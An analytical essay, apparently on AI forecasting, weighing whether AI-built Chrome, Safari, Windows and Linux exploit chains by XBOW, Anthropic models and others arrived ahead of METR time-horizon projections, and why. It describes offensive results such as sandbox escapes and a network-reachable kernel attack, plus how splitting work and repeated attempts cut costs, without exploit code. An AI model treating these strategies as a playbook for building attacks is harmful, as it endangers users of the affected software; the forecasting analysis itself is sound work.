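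The Chrome attack is the best comparison for XBOW's. It used four flaws to gain control of memory in the JavaScript engine, get past the inner sandbox, read the memory of a more privileged part of the browser, and run code outside the outer sandbox. On an ordinary Mac, it opened the Calculator app within seconds of the page loading. The flaws were new, and Google fixed them before Anthropic published.

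Public records confirm part of Anthropic's account. Google and Apple credit Anthropic and Claude for particular fixes, but Google's release notes don't credit them for all 62 Chrome flaws that Anthropic says it reported. All 62 were rated high or critical, and 13 were sandbox escapes. The public record for the Windows flaw doesn't identify who found it. None of these records shows how much of the work the model did alone.

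The dates of the fixes also show that 27 October is the wrong date for judging a forecast. Microsoft fixed the Windows flaw in April and Apple fixed the Safari flaws in June, so someone had found them by then. The Safari attack has the same effect as one of the browser exploits that staff extended with Mythos Preview, so some of this work may overlap with the April disclosure. A forecaster who counts both might be counting one exploit twice.

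The Linux attack looks like progress since April. Mythos Preview could not exploit any of the network-reachable kernel flaws it found, but by mid-October the newer model had built an attack that works over a network without a login. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, the general horizon would have grown about 2.7-fold in that period. This is a single success on servers using a particular feature, so it doesn't prove that such attacks have become routine.

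The browser chain that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra built is another case from outside Anthropic. It took 41 hours in total, much less than XBOW's six days, but the agent first built a chain for the wrong version of the target, and people had to notice the mistake.

### How early the chains arrived

The table uses the main projection from April 2026. It counts "weeks" for the kernel exploits as two to four 40-hour weeks. The 1,200-hour estimate is the best default for the browser chains because the AI systems had to find the flaws as well as exploit them.

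| Attack | Human labor | Projected date | Actual date | Difference | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, Linux kernel exploits | 80–160 hours | February–June 2027 | By April 2026 | 10–14 months | First instruction only |
| Mythos Preview, web page to kernel | 1,200 hours | July 2028 | By April 2026 | 27 months | Staff helped extend it |
| XBOW, Chrome | 1,200 hours | July 2028 | August 2026 | 23 months | People planned and steered |
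| XBOW, Chrome, by its own estimate | 4,160–6,240 hours | March–May 2029 | August 2026 | 31–33 months | Same |
| Anthropic, Chrome | 1,200 hours | July 2028 | By October 2026 | 21 months | "Little human involvement" |

Some of the difference is consistent with the projection, which gives the date when an agent should succeed half the time. Companies announce their successes and usually leave out how often they failed, so some successes should come well before that date. With a 16-hour horizon and a steepness b of 2/3, METR's curve predicts success on 18% of 160-hour tasks and 25% of 80-hour ones. Under this curve, nearly a dozen successful exploits after several thousand scans of Linux are not surprising.

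The 100 known Linux flaws are a fairer test because they include failures. If each exploit would have taken an expert about three weeks, or 128 hours, METR's curve predicts a 20% success rate. Mythos Preview succeeded on more than half of the 40 flaws it attempted, which is well above the prediction. But if it barely passed half, it exploited only a little over 20 of the original 100, which is close to the prediction. The true success rate is somewhere between the two, since many of the 60 rejected flaws may have been impossible to exploit. Anthropic's post also doesn't establish that these exploits would take an expert three weeks.

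Selection is a weaker explanation for the browser chains. The projected horizon in early August was about 30 hours, so a 1,200-hour chain was 40 times as long. On the same curve, one attempt at such a chain would succeed about 8% of the time. A team could succeed by trying repeatedly if its attempts were independent, but the curve is unreliable for tasks this much longer than the longest ones measured. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon may also have been much shorter than 30 hours, since the lowest of METR's tentative estimates was 11.3 hours.

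The unreleased model behind the October attacks could be well ahead of public models, in which case the public trend would underestimate its horizon. But the projected horizon in mid-October was only about 43 hours. Even if the model's horizon was four times that, a 1,200-hour chain would have been about seven times as long as its horizon.

### Whether splitting the labor explains the gap

XBOW's chain is good evidence that exploit work has usable checkpoints, which would make the original projection too late. Checkpoints save the most work when components have defined connections and can be replaced without rebuilding the others. XBOW's parallel campaigns produced components like this, and XBOW could replace one late in the project.

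Splitting the labor five ways explains only some of the gap. Five equal parts of a 1,200-hour chain would take 240 hours each, and the projected horizon reaches 240 hours in September 2027, 10 months earlier than for an unsplit chain but still 13 months after XBOW finished. The team would have needed about 40 equal parts to bring each one down to 30 hours.

Repeated attempts could cover the rest. A 240-hour part is eight times as long as the August horizon, so one attempt has a 20% chance of success on METR's curve. Fourteen independent attempts at each of the five parts would have about an 80% chance of completing all five. A total of $40,000 would allow at least $570 per attempt, almost three times the cost of a Mythos Preview run on ExploitBench.

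These numbers are only an illustration, because the five campaigns were not equal parts and real attempts are not independent. XBOW's backup routes made its attempts less dependent on each other by giving the agents different flaws to try.

Even XBOW's own labor estimate of 4,160 hours, about 140 times the August horizon, fits this account if it is too high. Replacing it with 1,200 hours reduces the gap to a factor of about 40, and dividing the work into five parts reduces it to about eight. Repeated attempts have to make up the rest.

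The Mythos Preview browser chain also supports splitting the work into parts, because staff joined an existing browser exploit to a separate sandbox escape and another exploit beyond it. In October, Anthropic had even more parts to choose from, with 13 sandbox escapes. Having that many means it matters less if one fails or a vendor patches the bug it uses.

The kernel exploits provide weaker support. Mythos Preview found and combined several vulnerabilities to cross a single boundary, and Carlini and colleagues don't describe anyone dividing that job into separate links. Based on the evidence Anthropic has published, the model may have made its own checkpoints as it worked, or it may have been able to sustain longer exploit work than its general horizon implied.

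### Whether people did the long-range planning

XBOW's case supports this explanation more strongly than any other. Throughout the six days, people made the decisions that keep a long project on course: choosing a target, abandoning an unpromising search and deciding which parts belong together. They also designed the connections between parts, so the division of labor worked well partly because experts had planned it.

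XBOW's chain therefore does not refute the projection for autonomous agents. If Dolan-Gavitt spent 60 hours steering, the human contribution alone was about twice the projected August horizon. GPT-5.6 Sol might have been able to make the same decisions by itself, but nobody tested that. The case does show that a company with one expert and $40,000 could build a chain like this using AI before horizons reached 1,200 hours.

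XBOW's work in the months before August is further evidence that human planning contributed. Its researchers had already completed one chain, so they knew more about which targets were promising and where the agents tended to go wrong. A team attempting its first Chrome chain with the same model would probably have taken longer than six days.

Anthropic's kernel work is evidence that multi-vulnerability exploits don't always require human planning. People gave Mythos Preview a general task, and the model identified flaws that would work together. In the test on known flaws, it also chose which of the 100 to attempt. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked for working exploits overnight and had one the next morning. Those engineers could not have supplied much expert planning, although most of the work described is closer to a single exploit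 than to a full browser chain.

The need for guidance can also disappear quickly. An independent company found that Claude Opus 4.6 could exploit one flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, but only with human guidance. Mythos Preview, released about two months later, found and exploited the same flaw without guidance after several hours of scanning. This was a relatively simple exploit of one vulnerability, so a full chain may need human planning for longer, but probably not years longer.

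For full chains, the October Chrome attack is the most important evidence and the hardest to judge. If Anthropic's staff only wrote the first instruction, AI built a browser chain autonomously about 21 months before the projected date. But "little human involvement" could mean they did more than that. With 13 sandbox escapes available, a single hint about which one to use could take a minute to write and save an agent weeks of work, so the hours people spent are a poor measure of how much they contributed.

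A record of every human message after the first instruction would mostly settle how much people steered the agents. It would need to include failed projects, because staff might have restarted the agents or changed the target several times before the successful attempt. Without that record, the fairest description is that AI systems have built browser chains with little human labor, and that Anthropic may have a chain that needed no steering.

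### Whether the agents found a shorter route

The labor estimates are for chains that people built from the flaws they happened to find. An agent that finds dozens of flaws can pick the easiest combination. A human expert might have built that chain in far less than 1,200 hours, in which case the agents didn't complete a 1,200-hour task.

The 62 Chrome flaws make this plausible. A human team that finds only one sandbox escape has to use it even if it is awkward, whereas Anthropic could choose among 13. Anthropic's Firefox 147 experiment shows how much the choice can matter, since nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes relied on the same two flaws. XBOW also benefited from searching broadly and having more flaws than it needed. Its chief executive, Oege de Moor, said in the press release that AI could combine separate flaws, including less severe ones, into a dangerous attack.

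The FreeBSD exploit is a clear example of an agent finding an easy route by searching widely. Mythos Preview scanned hundreds of files over several hours and found a flaw that the usual defenses against exploits happened not to cover. Carlini and colleagues call both the flaw and the exploit relatively straightforward. A person doing the same work would have spent most of their time searching the code, a task that is easy to divide among many copies of a model, and the hardest continuous piece of work was short.

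Some of the work in a chain is also much easier for agents than for people. Carlini and colleagues argue that language models get through tedious steps quickly, so defenses that mainly slow exploitation down may lose much of their value. The time people need for those steps still counts towards a task's length. If half the hours in a chain were tedious work that an agent almost never gets wrong, the difficult part would be half as long, and the projected date would be about four months too late. If nine-tenths were tedious, the date would be about 14 months too late.

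However, the agents still had to get through all of Chrome's main defenses. XBOW's chain crossed both sandboxes with three flaws, and Anthropic's did so with four. From the outside, these look much like chains human teams build. The agents may have had better flaws to work with, but they had to solve the same sequence of problems.

The penetration testers' estimate is even harder to reconcile with a shorter route. They were judging the exploits Mythos Preview wrote, so their estimate of weeks already applies to the route the model took. If the estimate is sound, the model completed work that would have taken skilled people weeks. A shorter route could still explain part of the gap for browser chains, because that comparison relies on the labor other teams put into different chains.

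Human experts could test this by building the October Chrome chain from the same four flaws, without seeing the finished exploit. If they needed 300 hours, the projected date would be October 2027, one year after the real chain instead of 21 months. They would also have to estimate how long they would have needed to find the flaws, since the measured time would exclude that search, which is where agents may have saved the most labor.
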